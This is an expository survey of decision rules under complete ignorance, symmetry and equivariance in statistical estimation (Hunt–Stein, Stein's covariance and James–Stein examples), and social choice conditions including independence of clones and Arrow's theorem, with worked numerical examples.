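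Laplace's rule violates column duplication. Suppose the investor divides scenario 1 into "scenario 1, with life on Mars" and "scenario 1, without life on Mars". Each stock pays the same in both. B's average rises to 42.5 and D's falls to 36.25, so Laplace's rule now picks B. Denœux points out that learning that Mars is lifeless would change the investment back to D.

A defender of Laplace's rule can object that if Martian life is a reason to divide scenario 1, it is also a reason to divide scenarios 2 and 3, and then every average stays the same. *Original position arguments* (De Coninck and Van De Putte, 2024) states a weaker axiom, which requires only that copying all the states the same number of times make no difference. Laplace's rule satisfies this axiom. The objection works for Mars, but some distinctions, such as the shade of a ball that turns out to be red, divide only one state.

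Symmetry also assumes more than ignorance. Puppe and Schlag point out that Milnor's proofs move payoffs freely between states, which makes sense only if the same payoffs are possible in each. Suppose a firm can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession, and only 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. No recession payoff could occur in a boom, so symmetry doesn't limit how a rule weighs recessions against booms. A rule that ranks acts only by their worst payoff in booms, whenever a boom is possible, satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. It ranks an act that pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom above one that pays 1 and 10, the opposite of maximin's ranking.

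Puppe and Schlag prove that the axioms again single out maximin if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap and the rule also satisfies a form of independence. This form of independence requires that the ranking of acts stay the same when every act is mixed with the same constant payoff in the same proportion.

### Splitting a state

The most serious conflict is among symmetry, column duplication and dominance. Suppose someone will draw a ball from an urn, and Ann knows nothing about the colours inside. She can bet on red or on "not red", and a winning bet pays 1. With the states "red" and "not red", the bets pay (1, 0) and (0, 1), so symmetry makes them equally good.

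Now divide "not red" into "blue" and "any other colour", and add a bet on blue.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Any other colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Column duplication requires the bets on red and "not red" to remain equally good, since each pays the same whether the ball is blue or green. Row adjunction keeps them equally good when the bet on blue is added. The bets on red and blue differ only by a swap of two states, so symmetry makes them equally good. By transitivity, the bets on "not red" and blue are then equally good. But "not red" wins whenever blue wins, and also if the ball is green, so by dominance it is better.

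If we keep symmetry, row adjunction, transitivity and dominance, "not red" ranks above red in the three-state table but equal to it in the two-state table, so the ranking depends on the description. Gustafsson (2022) uses an argument of this form in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* to prove that no rule satisfies all five conditions.

Milnor's own axioms avoid the contradiction because strict domination applies only when one act is better than another in every state. A bet on blue and a bet on "not red" both lose if the ball is red, so strict domination does not rank them.

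### If duplication never matters

In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) give the main reason to keep column duplication. On their view, complete ignorance includes having no fixed list of states. A person who splits "not red" into two possibilities has learned nothing about the urn, so the split should not affect the bet.

Their theorem shows that if a rule satisfies ordering, symmetry, row adjunction, column duplication and a weak form of dominance, it can depend only on each act's best and worst payoffs. This form of dominance requires an act to rank at least as high as another if its payoff is at least as high in every state.

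*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a short proof for three states, which the urn illustrates. Column duplication and symmetry make (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) equally good. An act that pays (0, ½, 1) ranks at least as high as (0, 0, 1) and no higher than (0, 1, 1), so all three are equally good. The piece also notes that slightly strengthening dominance makes the axioms inconsistent.

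The theorem does not determine how to combine the best and worst payoffs. Linearity, continuity and strict domination lead to Hurwicz's weighted average, but not to any particular weight. Convexity leads to maximin instead. Suppose (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) are equally good. A coin toss between them yields expected payoffs of (0, 4, 4), which by convexity is at least as good as either. Since only the best and worst payoffs matter, lowering the best payoff from 8 to 4 does not make the act worse. Repeating the step lowers it to 2, then 1, and by continuity to 0, so a higher best payoff cannot make an act better.

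The resulting rules can recommend very poor choices. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, imagines finding a discarded plastic bag in a park. A companion who knows no more about it than you do offers a deal. If the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with R.H.S. in green ink, you pay a penny, and otherwise you receive a million pounds. Maximin recommends refusing. Hurwicz's rule recommends accepting if the best payoff has more than a minute weight, but it ranks this deal equal to the reverse deal, in which you receive the million if the bag contains the tetrahedron and otherwise pay the penny.

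A defender could reply that anyone who finds the tetrahedron unlikely is not completely ignorant. That is a fair answer to the plastic bag example, but it doesn't apply to the bets on blue and "not red". However little Ann knows and however she divides the states, "not red" wins whenever blue does, and in other cases too, yet maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank the two bets equally.

With infinitely many states, maximin can violate strict domination. If one act pays 1/*n* in state *n* and another pays 2/*n*, the second is better in every state, but both payoffs come arbitrarily close to 0, so maximin ranks the acts equally. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, accept such results because cautious choice aims to avoid disasters, not to achieve the best outcome. This defence is weak here, because the better act is no more exposed to disaster.

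Another way to keep column duplication is to weaken transitivity. The protective criterion ignores states in which two acts pay the same and compares their worst payoffs in the remaining states. It ranks red equal to "not red", red equal to blue, and "not red" above blue. Congar and Maniquet, in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, require only strict preferences to be transitive. They find that only the protective criterion, its counterpart based on best payoffs, and a combination of the two also satisfy column duplication, a strong form of dominance and two further conditions. The drawback is that Ann could exchange "not red" for red and then red for blue, regard each exchange as fair, and end up with a bet she considers worse than her original one.

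### If descriptions do matter

Gustafsson would give up column duplication. Critics usually reject Laplace's rule because its ranking depends on how one divides the states, and the division seems arbitrary. Gustafsson replies that this objection applies equally to every rule that satisfies the other four conditions. The familiar rivals maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret avoid the defect, but all three violate dominance, and minimax regret also violates row adjunction. Leximin, which breaks ties in maximin by comparing the second-worst payoffs, then the third-worst, and so on, satisfies dominance but violates column duplication.

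The argument establishes that any rule satisfying the other conditions must depend to some extent on how states are divided, but some rules depend on it more than others. Splitting states can change leximin's ranking of two acts only if their worst payoffs are equal. Under Laplace's rule, if the lower-ranked of two acts has the higher payoff in some state, splitting that state into enough copies reverses the ranking.

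There is also a positive argument for Laplace's rule. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, derives equal probabilities from ordering and independence. Suppose Ann considers bets on red and on "not red" equally good, and a fair coin will decide which one she gets. By independence, this arrangement is as good as either bet. It also gives her a 50% chance of winning, whatever is in the urn, so each bet must be worth as much to her as a known 50% chance. Sinn extends the argument to any number of states by rotating the payoffs among them.

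Many people reject the conclusion in practice and pay more to bet on an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls than on one with unknown proportions. Sinn considers this preference a mistake. Milnor's convexity axiom permits it, because convexity allows the coin toss to be better than either bet, whereas independence requires the toss to be equally good. Anyone who values replacing an unknown chance with a known one can therefore resist Sinn's argument.

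Someone who accepts the argument still needs to know which states to treat as equally likely. Sinn discusses an example of Leonard Savage's in which an urn contains two white balls, two black balls or one of each. If these are the states, the probability of one of each is 1/3. If the order of drawing also counts, there are four states and the probability is 1/2. Sinn suggests treating the two divisions as equally plausible, which gives an average of 5/12. But a third division, into "same colour" and "different colours", also gives 1/2 and would raise the average to 4/9, so the answer depends on which divisions a person has thought of.

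Gustafsson tentatively suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them. He counts all possible acts, not just the available ones, because otherwise adding an act to the menu could change the division into states, and with it the ranking of the other acts. He concedes that the principle would probably produce an enormous number of states, since it is possible to bet on almost any distinction. His main claim is only that the problem of finding a good division is not unique to Laplace's rule.

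Giving equal probabilities to an act's possible outcomes instead of to states doesn't help either. The bets on blue and "not red" each have two possible outcomes, winning and losing, so this version ranks them equally and violates dominance.

Schwarz takes Gustafsson's theorem as evidence for a different conclusion, that there is no good way to decide without probabilities. He grants that some of the five conditions are disputable. Lara Buchak has argued that risk-averse people need not respect dominance, and Amartya Sen has argued that polite people may let an added option affect their choice. Schwarz answers that the theorem applies even to an agent that cares only about its own immediate pleasure and has neither of these reasons to violate the conditions.

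He also doubts Gustafsson's way of dividing the states. Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all of them black, and can bet on whether the next one will be black. A raven can be non-black in many ways, and for any two of them, some possible bet would pay differently. Assigning equal probabilities to states divided this finely would favour betting against black, despite the evidence.

Schwarz prefers a proposal by the philosopher Roger White, who gives two possibilities equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. This handles the raven example, but Schwarz says a rule that first tells people what to believe is no longer a rule for deciding under ignorance. He thinks real decision makers can always assign probabilities, at least vague ones. If so, the symmetry between states should come from the evidence and not from the layout of the table. That seems the best lesson to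 draw, although judging when evidence is neutral remains difficult.

### From states to persons

Symmetry between states can also support equal treatment of people. In an original position argument, people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Being Ann and being Ben are then two states of the world, so ignoring which state an outcome occurs in means ignoring who receives it. Maskin uses a similar translation to apply results about ignorance to social choice. Symmetry becomes anonymity, and dominance becomes a strong form of the Pareto condition.

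De Coninck and Van De Putte make the construction exact. They pair each ordinary state with each way of assigning individuals to positions in society, then apply a one-person decision rule to the enlarged table. Maximin then yields John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the option that is best for the worst-off. Laplace's rule yields the principle of average utility, which John Harsanyi defended.

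Suppose one policy gives three people welfare levels of 1, 9 and 9, and another gives each of them 2. Rawls's difference principle selects the equal policy, and Harsanyi's principle selects the unequal one, whose average is 6.3. Their disagreement is partly about column duplication, which, applied to people instead of states, makes the number of people at each welfare level irrelevant. Dominance is a problem here too, because the difference principle ranks (1, 9, 9) and (1, 9, 5) equally, even though the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. Sen criticized the principle for this. A lexical version, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, avoids the problem but violates column duplication, as leximin does.

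De Coninck and Van De Putte prove, roughly, that a social rule can have this kind of support only if who gets what in which state makes no difference to the rule. Suppose Ann and Ben both want an indivisible good worth 1. One policy gives it to Ann in both of two possible states. The other gives it to Ann in the first state and to Ben in the second. In the enlarged table, each policy yields 1 in two of the four states and 0 in the rest, so they are equally good by symmetry. Yet many people would consider the second policy fairer, because it gives Ben a chance. De Coninck and Van De Putte suggest that those who want to keep both original position arguments and this judgment need a richer model that distinguishes not knowing who one is from not knowing what the world is like.

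## When symmetric rules are safe and when they cost accuracy

It is hard to settle by intuition whether a rule should treat unknown states alike. In statistics, we can also test this by calculating how accurate a symmetric rule is and comparing it with asymmetric ones.

An estimator is a decision rule *f* that takes data and returns an estimate of an unknown parameter θ. A loss function sets the penalty for each error, often the error squared. The risk of *f* at θ is its expected loss over the data that could arise if θ is the true value.

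Dominance works as before, but here the states are the possible values of θ, and lower risk is better. An estimator is admissible if nothing dominates it. It is minimax if its highest risk is as low as possible, which is the counterpart of maximin under ignorance. A minimax estimator can be inadmissible, because another estimator can match its worst case and do better everywhere else.

### Changing the origin

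Suppose a surveyor measures the height of a hill once, with an error that has mean zero and variance 1. The surveyor can count heights from sea level or from the valley floor. This choice affects neither the errors nor their penalties, so the estimation problem is invariant under shifts. Zhou and Nayak (2014), in *On the equivariance criterion in statistical prediction*, give two reasons for equivariance in such a case. The units or coordinates should not affect the decision, and two problems with the same structure call for the same rule. Together, these principles require that *f*(*x* + *c*) = *f*(*x*) + *c* for every shift *c*, where *f*(*x*) is the height estimated from the measurement *x*.

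Every estimator that meets this requirement has the form *f*(*x*) = *x* + *k* for some fixed number *k*. Its error is the measurement error plus *k*, however high the hill is, so its risk under squared error is 1 + *k*² at every θ. The best choice is therefore *k* = 0, which means reporting the reading itself. In general, equivariant estimators have constant risk whenever the transformations can turn any parameter value into any other. Each estimator's risk is then a single number, which makes the best one much easier to find.

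### The Hunt–Stein theorem

The best equivariant estimator could still do worse in its worst case than some estimator without the symmetry. Gilbert Hunt and Charles Stein found conditions under which this cannot happen. They lost their manuscript and never published the result (Eaton and George, 2021, *Charles Stein and Invariance*), but Erich Lehmann made it widely known. The original theorem concerned statistical tests, and others extended it to estimation.

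In the finite case, averaging is enough. Suppose an object lies either 3 metres east or 3 metres west of a post, and we have no data. The guess "3 metres east" has a squared error of 0 if the object is in the east and 36 if it is in the west. For the guess "3 metres west", these errors are reversed. The average of the two guesses is the post, which has a squared error of 9 in both cases.

The same method works for any estimator *f* and any finite group of transformations, meaning a set that contains the reverse of each transformation and the result of applying any two in succession. For each transformation *g*, we can transform the data by *g*, apply *f*, and undo *g* on the answer. The risk of this estimator at θ equals the risk of *f* at *g*(θ). Averaging the answers over all *g* gives an equivariant estimator. With squared error, the loss from an average of several estimates is never more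 than the average of their losses. The risk of the averaged estimator at θ is therefore at most the average risk of *f* over the values *g*(θ), which cannot exceed the highest risk of *f*. For losses without this property, we can pick one transformation at random instead of averaging.

This guarantee covers only the worst case. In the example, averaging raises the squared error from 0 to 9 if the object is in the east, so anyone with good reason to expect it there should keep the lopsided guess. The theorem also doesn't identify the minimax rule. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026), which proves a version for another kind of statistical inference, describes the theorem as a reduction principle that narrows the search to equivariant procedures. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) extends the result to estimation with a statistical model that may be wrong.

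### Infinitely many transformations

A line has infinitely many shifts, and no probability distribution gives them all equal weight. We can instead average the estimator over the shifts from −*n* to *n* and let *n* grow. If *n* is 1,000, this window still covers 99.75% of its original range after moving by 5. The larger the window, the smaller the fraction of it that a given shift changes, so the averaged estimator approaches equivariance.

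A group is amenable if it has such windows, which any fixed transformation leaves almost unchanged once they are large enough. *Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (Orbanz, 2024) uses this definition to connect the Hunt–Stein theorem with the simple averaging that programmers use to build equivariant neural networks. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) lists all finite groups and all commutative groups (those in which the order of transformations doesn't matter) as amenable. Groups of changes of origin, scale, or both are also amenable. *A unified minimax result for restricted parameter spaces* (2012) explains that amenability guarantees an equivariant minimax estimator whenever a minimax estimator exists.

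*Optimal estimators for threshold-based quality measures* (Abrams, Ganzell and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the group is not amenable and requiring symmetry substantially reduces accuracy. We can picture it as an infinite road network without loops, where three roads, labelled *a*, *b* and *c*, meet at every junction. Someone hides at a junction, and we must guess which one after learning the location of one of its three neighbours, each with probability 1/3.

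The network looks the same from every junction, so an equivariant rule must give the same directions from every location we might learn, such as "take road *a*". This succeeds only if *a* is the road to the hiding place, which happens a third of the time. We can do better by picking any junction as home and always guessing the neighbour that is one step closer to home. If the person is hiding at home, the guess is always right. Otherwise, two of the three neighbours of the hiding place are further from home than it is, and the guess is right from either of them. The rule therefore succeeds at least two-thirds of the time wherever the person hides, which is double the equivariant rule's success rate. Abrams and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee a higher rate.

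Averaging fails here because moving a window by one step always changes a large share of its junctions. However far the window extends around home in this network, about half of its junctions lie on its outer edge.

### Stein's covariance example

Stein found a more practical failure in 1956. A covariance matrix records how much each of several variables varies and how they vary together. Suppose we have *n* independent observations of *p* normally distributed variables whose means are zero, and want to estimate their covariance matrix Σ. The problem stays the same if we replace the variables with combinations of them, such as replacing two test scores with their sum and difference.

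Let *S* be the sum of the products *XX*′ over the observations, where *X* is the column of values in one observation and *X*′ is that column written as a row. The only estimates that are equivariant under all such replacements are multiples of *S*. Stein measured the loss from an estimate *A* by tr(*A*Σ⁻¹) − log det(*A*Σ⁻¹) − *p*. With one variable, this is *r* − log *r* − 1, where *r* is the ratio of the estimated variance to the true one. The loss is zero when the estimate is correct, and it does not depend on the units. The best multiple of *S* under this loss is *S*/*n*.

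James and Stein derive the better estimator in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*. It gives up part of the symmetry by ordering the variables. With two variables, *S* splits into two parts. One contains all the variation in the first variable and the variation in the second that goes with it, and the other contains the remaining variation in the second. The two estimators differ only in how they weight these parts.

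| Estimator | Weight on the first part | Weight on the second part | Risk with *n* = 2 | Risk with *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully equivariant | 1/*n* | 1/*n* | 2.54 | 0.324 |
| Dependent on the order | 1/(*n* + 1) | 1/(*n* − 1) | 2.25 | 0.314 |

Both estimators have constant risk, so it is enough to compare them when the two variables are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. In that case, the entries on the diagonal of the first part add up to *n* + 1 on average, because the first variable contributes *n* and chance correlation with the second contributes 1. In the second part they add up to only *n* − 1. If the weights are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the risk is a constant plus

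(*n* + 1)*d*₁ − log *d*₁ + (*n* − 1)*d*₂ − log *d*₂.

The weights 1/(*n* + 1) and 1/(*n* − 1) minimize this sum. Full symmetry requires equal weights, because neither variable can count as the first, and the best equal weight is 1/*n*. Using it adds log(*n*²/(*n*² − 1)) to the risk, which is positive for every *n* but shrinks quickly with more observations.

The order-dependent estimator is still equivariant under rescaling either variable and adding multiples of the first to the second. These transformations form an amenable group that can turn any covariance matrix into any other, so the best estimator that is equivariant under this smaller group has constant risk and is minimax. The fully equivariant estimator has higher risk everywhere, so it is neither minimax nor admissible, and the group of all the replacements is therefore not amenable.

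Even the better estimator is inadmissible. James and Stein point out that we can improve it by also computing the estimate with the variables in another order and averaging the results. This averaging restores a small, finite symmetry, which improves accuracy even though imposing the full symmetry reduces it.

James and Stein concede that their problem is "somewhat artificial", but Eaton and George consider it "rather serious" because statisticians so often rely on the full symmetry when they analyse several variables. Evidence from finance supports taking the problem seriously. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Covariance Matrices*, Yekutieli, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used 60 months of returns at a time to look for the least volatile combination of 49 US industry portfolios. Every multiple of the sample covariance matrix leads to the same combination, and its later returns had an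 annual standard deviation of 25.3%. An estimator that is equivariant only under rotations reduced this to 12.7%. Another estimator, which is not equivariant even under rotations and assumes that a common market factor drives all the industries, achieved 12.5%, but that small improvement could easily be due to chance.

### Estimating several means at once

The group of shifts is amenable, so the best shift-equivariant estimator is minimax, but it can still be inadmissible. Suppose we measure *p* quantities θ once each, with independent normal errors of variance 1, and the loss is the total squared error. The usual estimate, the list of readings *X*, is the best estimator that is equivariant under shifts of each quantity's origin, and its risk is *p* at every θ.

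Statisticians had expected this estimator to be admissible for any number of quantities. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that it is admissible for one or two quantities but not for three or more. James and Stein later gave a simple formula that dominates it:

*f*(*X*) = (1 − (*p* − 2)/‖*X*‖²) *X*,

where ‖*X*‖² is the sum of the squared readings. If there are ten readings and their squares add up to 50, the factor is 1 − 8/50 = 0.84, so each estimate is 16% closer to zero than the reading.

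The risk of this estimator is *p* − (*p* − 2)² E[1/(*p* − 2 + 2*K*)], where *K* is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean ‖θ‖²/2. If all the true values are zero, *K* is always 0 and the risk is *p* − (*p* − 2) = 2. For ten quantities, the usual estimator's risk is 10. If each of the ten true values is 1, this estimator's risk is about 6.2. It stays below 10 but approaches it as the true values move away from zero.

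Pulling the readings towards zero helps because errors tend to push them outwards. On average, ‖*X*‖² exceeds ‖θ‖² by *p*. If we replace *p* − 2 in the formula with another number *b*, the risk is lower than that of the unadjusted readings by [2*b*(*p* − 2) − *b*²] times the average of 1/‖*X*‖². This reduction is positive for *b* between 0 and 2(*p* − 2) and largest at *b* = *p* − 2. With only two quantities, no positive *b* helps. Brown and Zhao (2012), in *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage*, explain the number 2 roughly as follows. Errors at right angles to the true vector θ make the readings too long, and there are *p* − 1 such directions. Random variation along θ cancels the benefit from one of them, which leaves *p* − 2.

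We can pull the readings towards any point *v* chosen in advance, not only zero, and the result still dominates the usual estimator. But none of these estimators is equivariant under shifts. Suppose five of the ten readings are 1 and five are 3, so that the factor is 0.84 and a reading of 3 becomes 2.52. If we instead measure from a point 2 units lower, the readings are 3 and 5, the factor is 0.953, and a reading of 5 becomes 4.76, which is 2.76 on the original scale rather than 2.52.

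Every equivariant estimator has a constant risk of at least *p*. The James–Stein estimator has a risk below *p* everywhere, so it dominates them all. In Stein's words, any admissible estimator for three or more quantities "involves an arbitrary choice". Such a choice is necessary for admissibility but not sufficient, since the James–Stein estimator makes one and is still inadmissible.

Requiring equivariance under rotations around a fixed origin does not cause the same loss of accuracy. Stein shows that an estimator that is admissible among rotation-equivariant estimators is admissible among all estimators. If any estimator dominated it, averaging that estimator over all rotations would produce an equivariant one that also dominated it.

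### Who gains, and where the origin comes from

The James–Stein estimator reduces the total error but can make the estimate of a single quantity much worse. Suppose that of 100 true values, one is 10 and the rest are 0. The James–Stein factor is then about one half, so the estimate of the value of 10 is about 5, and its squared error is about 25 instead of 1. The errors of the other 99 fall from 99 in total to about 25. If the values describe 100 patients, the estimates become more accurate for 99 of them and much less accurate for the unusual one. Stein thought this concentration of error might be intolerable for some purposes and advised splitting large problems into smaller groups. He added that little or no improvement may be possible if the loss is the largest single error instead of the total. Someone who cares about only one of the quantities therefore has no reason to give up the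 usual estimate.

The origin can also reflect real knowledge. Stein considers using the results of an earlier experiment as the origin. If that experiment was as precise as the new one and there are many quantities, the total squared error falls by about half, nearly as much as if we pooled the two experiments. The method works even if we don't know how precise the earlier experiment was. A bad origin reduces the total risk only slightly, but doesn't increase it. With ten quantities and an origin so far off that the squared distances from the true values add up to 1,000, the risk is still about 9.94.

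Defenders of equivariance can reply that such knowledge belongs in the input. If the input includes *v* as well as the readings, shifting both shifts the estimates by the same amount, much as weighting votes by stakes is anonymous when the stakes are part of the input. This is a good reply when *v* comes from an earlier experiment. Without an earlier experiment, the average of the readings can serve as *v* if there are at least four quantities and *p* − 3 replaces *p* − 2 in the formula. The estimator is then equivariant only when all the readings shift by the same amount.

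A symmetric problem therefore need not have a symmetric best solution. Symmetry guarantees only that if pulling the readings towards one origin is a good rule, pulling them towards any other is equally good for correspondingly shifted true values, so the set of good rules is symmetric even if no rule in it is. A committee that must choose one winner from a Condorcet cycle faces a similar problem, but it can draw lots. Averaging over possible origins does not work here, because as the range of origins widens, most of them are too far away to move the estimates noticeably, and the average approaches the inadmissible estimator *X*.

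## Adding, removing and duplicating options

Anonymity and neutrality apply to a fixed list of options. In practice, candidates enter and withdraw, and someone who wants a proposal to pass can submit several versions of it. Theorists have proposed three conditions on how the other options may affect a choice, and people often confuse them:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns changes in preferences. If voters change their minds only about other options, the group ranking of A and B must stay the same.
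- Contraction consistency concerns shorter menus. If preferences stay the same, an option chosen from a menu must still be chosen after other options drop out.
- Independence of clones concerns duplicates. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other, with nothing else in between. Adding or removing a clone must not change whether some member of the set wins, or whether any particular option outside it does.

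The Borda count violates all three. It gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three voters rank A over B, two rank B over A, and someone then nominates B′, a slightly worse copy of B.

| Options and ballots | A | B | B′ | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B | 3 | 2 | – | A |
| B′ added, and everyone ranks it last | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
| B′ added, and everyone ranks it just below B | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |

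The ballots in the last two rows differ only in where two voters place B′. Each voter ranks A and B in the same order in both rows, yet the group ranking of the two reverses, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If B′ is removed in the last row, B no longer wins, which violates contraction consistency. Because B and B′ are clones in that row, this also violates independence of clones.

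B gains from its copy because all five voters rank B above B′, while only three rank A above B′. With enough copies, B can overcome almost any majority. If 90% of voters prefer A to B, nine copies ranked just below B are enough for B to win.

Other rules satisfy some of the conditions. Comparing two options by majority vote satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, because A beats B by three votes to two whatever people think of B′. Always choosing the highest available option on one fixed ranking satisfies contraction consistency. Minimax regret violates this condition, which John Nash used in his theory of bargaining.

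Instant-runoff voting satisfies independence of clones. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the next remaining option, so an eliminated clone's votes go to another clone. But it violates contraction consistency. Suppose four voters rank the options A, C, B, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. C is eliminated, and B beats A five to four. Without A, C would have beaten B six to three.

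### The candidate who dies

Kenneth Arrow's defence of his condition added to the confusion. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he imagines that a candidate dies after people have voted. He argues that officials should delete the candidate's name from every ballot and apply the rule to the remaining names, because the result should not depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

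Officials can follow this advice under a Borda count by recalculating the points. Arrow objects to the Borda count with a different example, in which two voters rank four candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. Here *x* wins, but if *y* drops out, *x* and *z* tie. The result changes because the set of candidates changes while everyone's preferences stay the same, so the example does not violate the condition he later uses in his theorem.

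Officials could instead keep the original points and choose the surviving candidate with the most. This satisfies contraction consistency but violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, because opinions about the dead candidate affect the other candidates' points. Independence follows if a group must use the same ranking to choose from every menu and may consider only preferences among the options on that menu. The ranking of A and B must then match the choice between A and B alone, which can depend only on preferences between those two.

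### Arrow's theorem

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. In a Condorcet cycle, every option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner and majority voting fails to produce a ranking. Arrow asked whether any other aggregation rule could do better.

His theorem, in the standard form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that with at least three options and a finite number of people, no aggregation rule satisfies all of these conditions:

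- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, *x* ranks above *y*.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.
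- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank *x* and *y*.

One proof uses decisive groups. A group is decisive over *x* and *y* if *x* ranks above *y* whenever all its members prefer *x* to *y*.

Suppose a group gets *x* ranked above *y* when all its members prefer *x* to *y* and everyone else prefers *y* to *x*. By independence, it does so whenever people are divided in this way. The group is then also decisive for *x* over any third option *z*. To prove this, take any profile in which the members prefer *x* to *z*. By independence, moving *y* does not affect the collective ranking of *x* and *z*, so we can put *y* between them on the members' ballots and above both on everyone else's. Then *x* ranks above *y* by our assumption about the group, and *y* ranks above *z* by the Pareto condition. By transitivity, *x* ranks above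 *z*, however the non-members rank those two. A similar argument replaces *x* instead of *y*, and repeating these steps shows that the group is decisive over every pair.

Next, split any decisive group of two or more people into two parts, G and H, and give people these preferences:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| H | *y*, *z*, *x* |
| Everyone else | *z*, *x*, *y* |

Everyone in G and H prefers *y* to *z*, so *y* ranks above *z*. If *y* also ranks above *x*, H has prevailed against everyone else. If it does not, *x* ranks at least as high as *y* and therefore above *z*, so G has prevailed against everyone else. In either case, a smaller group is decisive over every pair. The whole population is decisive by the Pareto condition, so we can keep splitting the decisive group until one person remains, who is a dictator.

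Each premise is necessary, because without it some rule satisfies the others.

| Premise | Role in the proof | Rule that satisfies the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Allows us to move *y* freely and to use a cycle | Majority voting on a suitable restricted domain |
| Social ordering | Combines "*x* above *y*" and "*y* above *z*" | Pairwise majority voting, which can cycle |
| Weak Pareto | Makes the whole population decisive | A fixed ranking that ignores the voters |
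| Nondictatorship | Contradicts the conclusion | Adopting Ann's ranking |
| Independence | Extends a result in one profile to others | The Borda count |

The restricted domain in the table can arise when the options lie on a line. If an odd number of colleagues are choosing an office temperature, and each likes a temperature less the further it is above or below their favourite, majority voting always gives a ranking. Duncan Black proved this in 1948. His result is little help when the options differ in several respects.

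Relaxing the ordering condition achieves less. Allan Gibbard showed that if only strict preferences must be transitive, every rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions gives power to an oligarchy. The group adopts any strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and each oligarch can stop the group from adopting the opposite of any strict preference they hold. Hardly anyone wants to give up the Pareto condition or accept a dictator, so most of the debate is about independence.

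### What independence prevents and what it discards

The main practical argument for independence is that a group can rank A and B by asking people only about A and B. According to the Stanford University course notes *Preference Aggregation*, Arrow said in 1967 that the condition was stricter than desirable but avoided the need for limitless information about unavailable options.

Independence also prevents some kinds of manipulation. Suppose one voter ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins the Borda count by eight points to seven. If the first voter insincerely moves B to last place, B's score falls to six and A wins. Under independence, this move could not change how A and B rank against each other, because the voter ranks A above B on both ballots.

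The argument about information is weaker for options that are on the ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on work by Gerry Mackie. In the 2000 US presidential election, it was reasonable to ignore how voters would have compared Al Gore and George W. Bush with Abraham Lincoln. But independence also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was a candidate, even though a ranked ballot could easily have recorded them.

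Such opinions may be evidence of how strongly people feel. If Ann ranks eight options between A and B, and Ben ranks B immediately above A, Ann probably has more at stake. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce 2021) gives another example, the judgment of Solomon, and credits it to Piotr Dworczak. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon proposes cutting it in half. Each woman most wants the baby herself, but one would rather give it up than have it killed, and Solomon awards it to her. If the women had swapped their views on killing it, he would have chosen the other woman, even though each woman's preference between the two possible awards would have been the same. His decision therefore violates independence.

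Pearce also uses Arrow's theorem against the condition. He imagines an observer who wants to rank options by how good they would be for people, but knows only how each person ranks them. She forms consistent expectations from those rankings, agrees with any unanimous preference, and treats everyone alike. Her rankings satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions, so they must violate independence. Pearce concludes that the theorem shows the value of the information that independence discards, and that it is not a paradox about democracy.

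This is a strong objection to independence as a requirement of rationality, but it does not show that the Borda count uses the extra information well. Amartya Sen pointed out that a small gap in value can contain many options and a large gap none, depending on what people happened to propose. The two voters who rank both B and B′ above A seem to care more about beating A than before, but only because someone nominated a copy. Ranks are better evidence of intensity when the list of options was drawn up without regard to who would benefit.

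Maskin (2025) proposes a compromise in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. The group ranking of A and B may depend on how each voter ranks them and how many options the voter places between them, but on nothing else about the other options. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and several others that most familiar rules satisfy.

Maskin argues that the modified condition still prevents vote-splitting. Plurality voting penalizes a side for nominating copies. For example, if 60% of voters support A and 40% support B, a copy of A that takes half of A's supporters makes B win. Under Maskin's condition, moving an option from below both A and B to above both cannot reverse the order of A and B, because the number of options between them doesn't change. But the condition permits the reversal in the example with B′, which lies between B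 and A on two ballots. The Borda count, by contrast with plurality voting, rewards a side for nominating copies.

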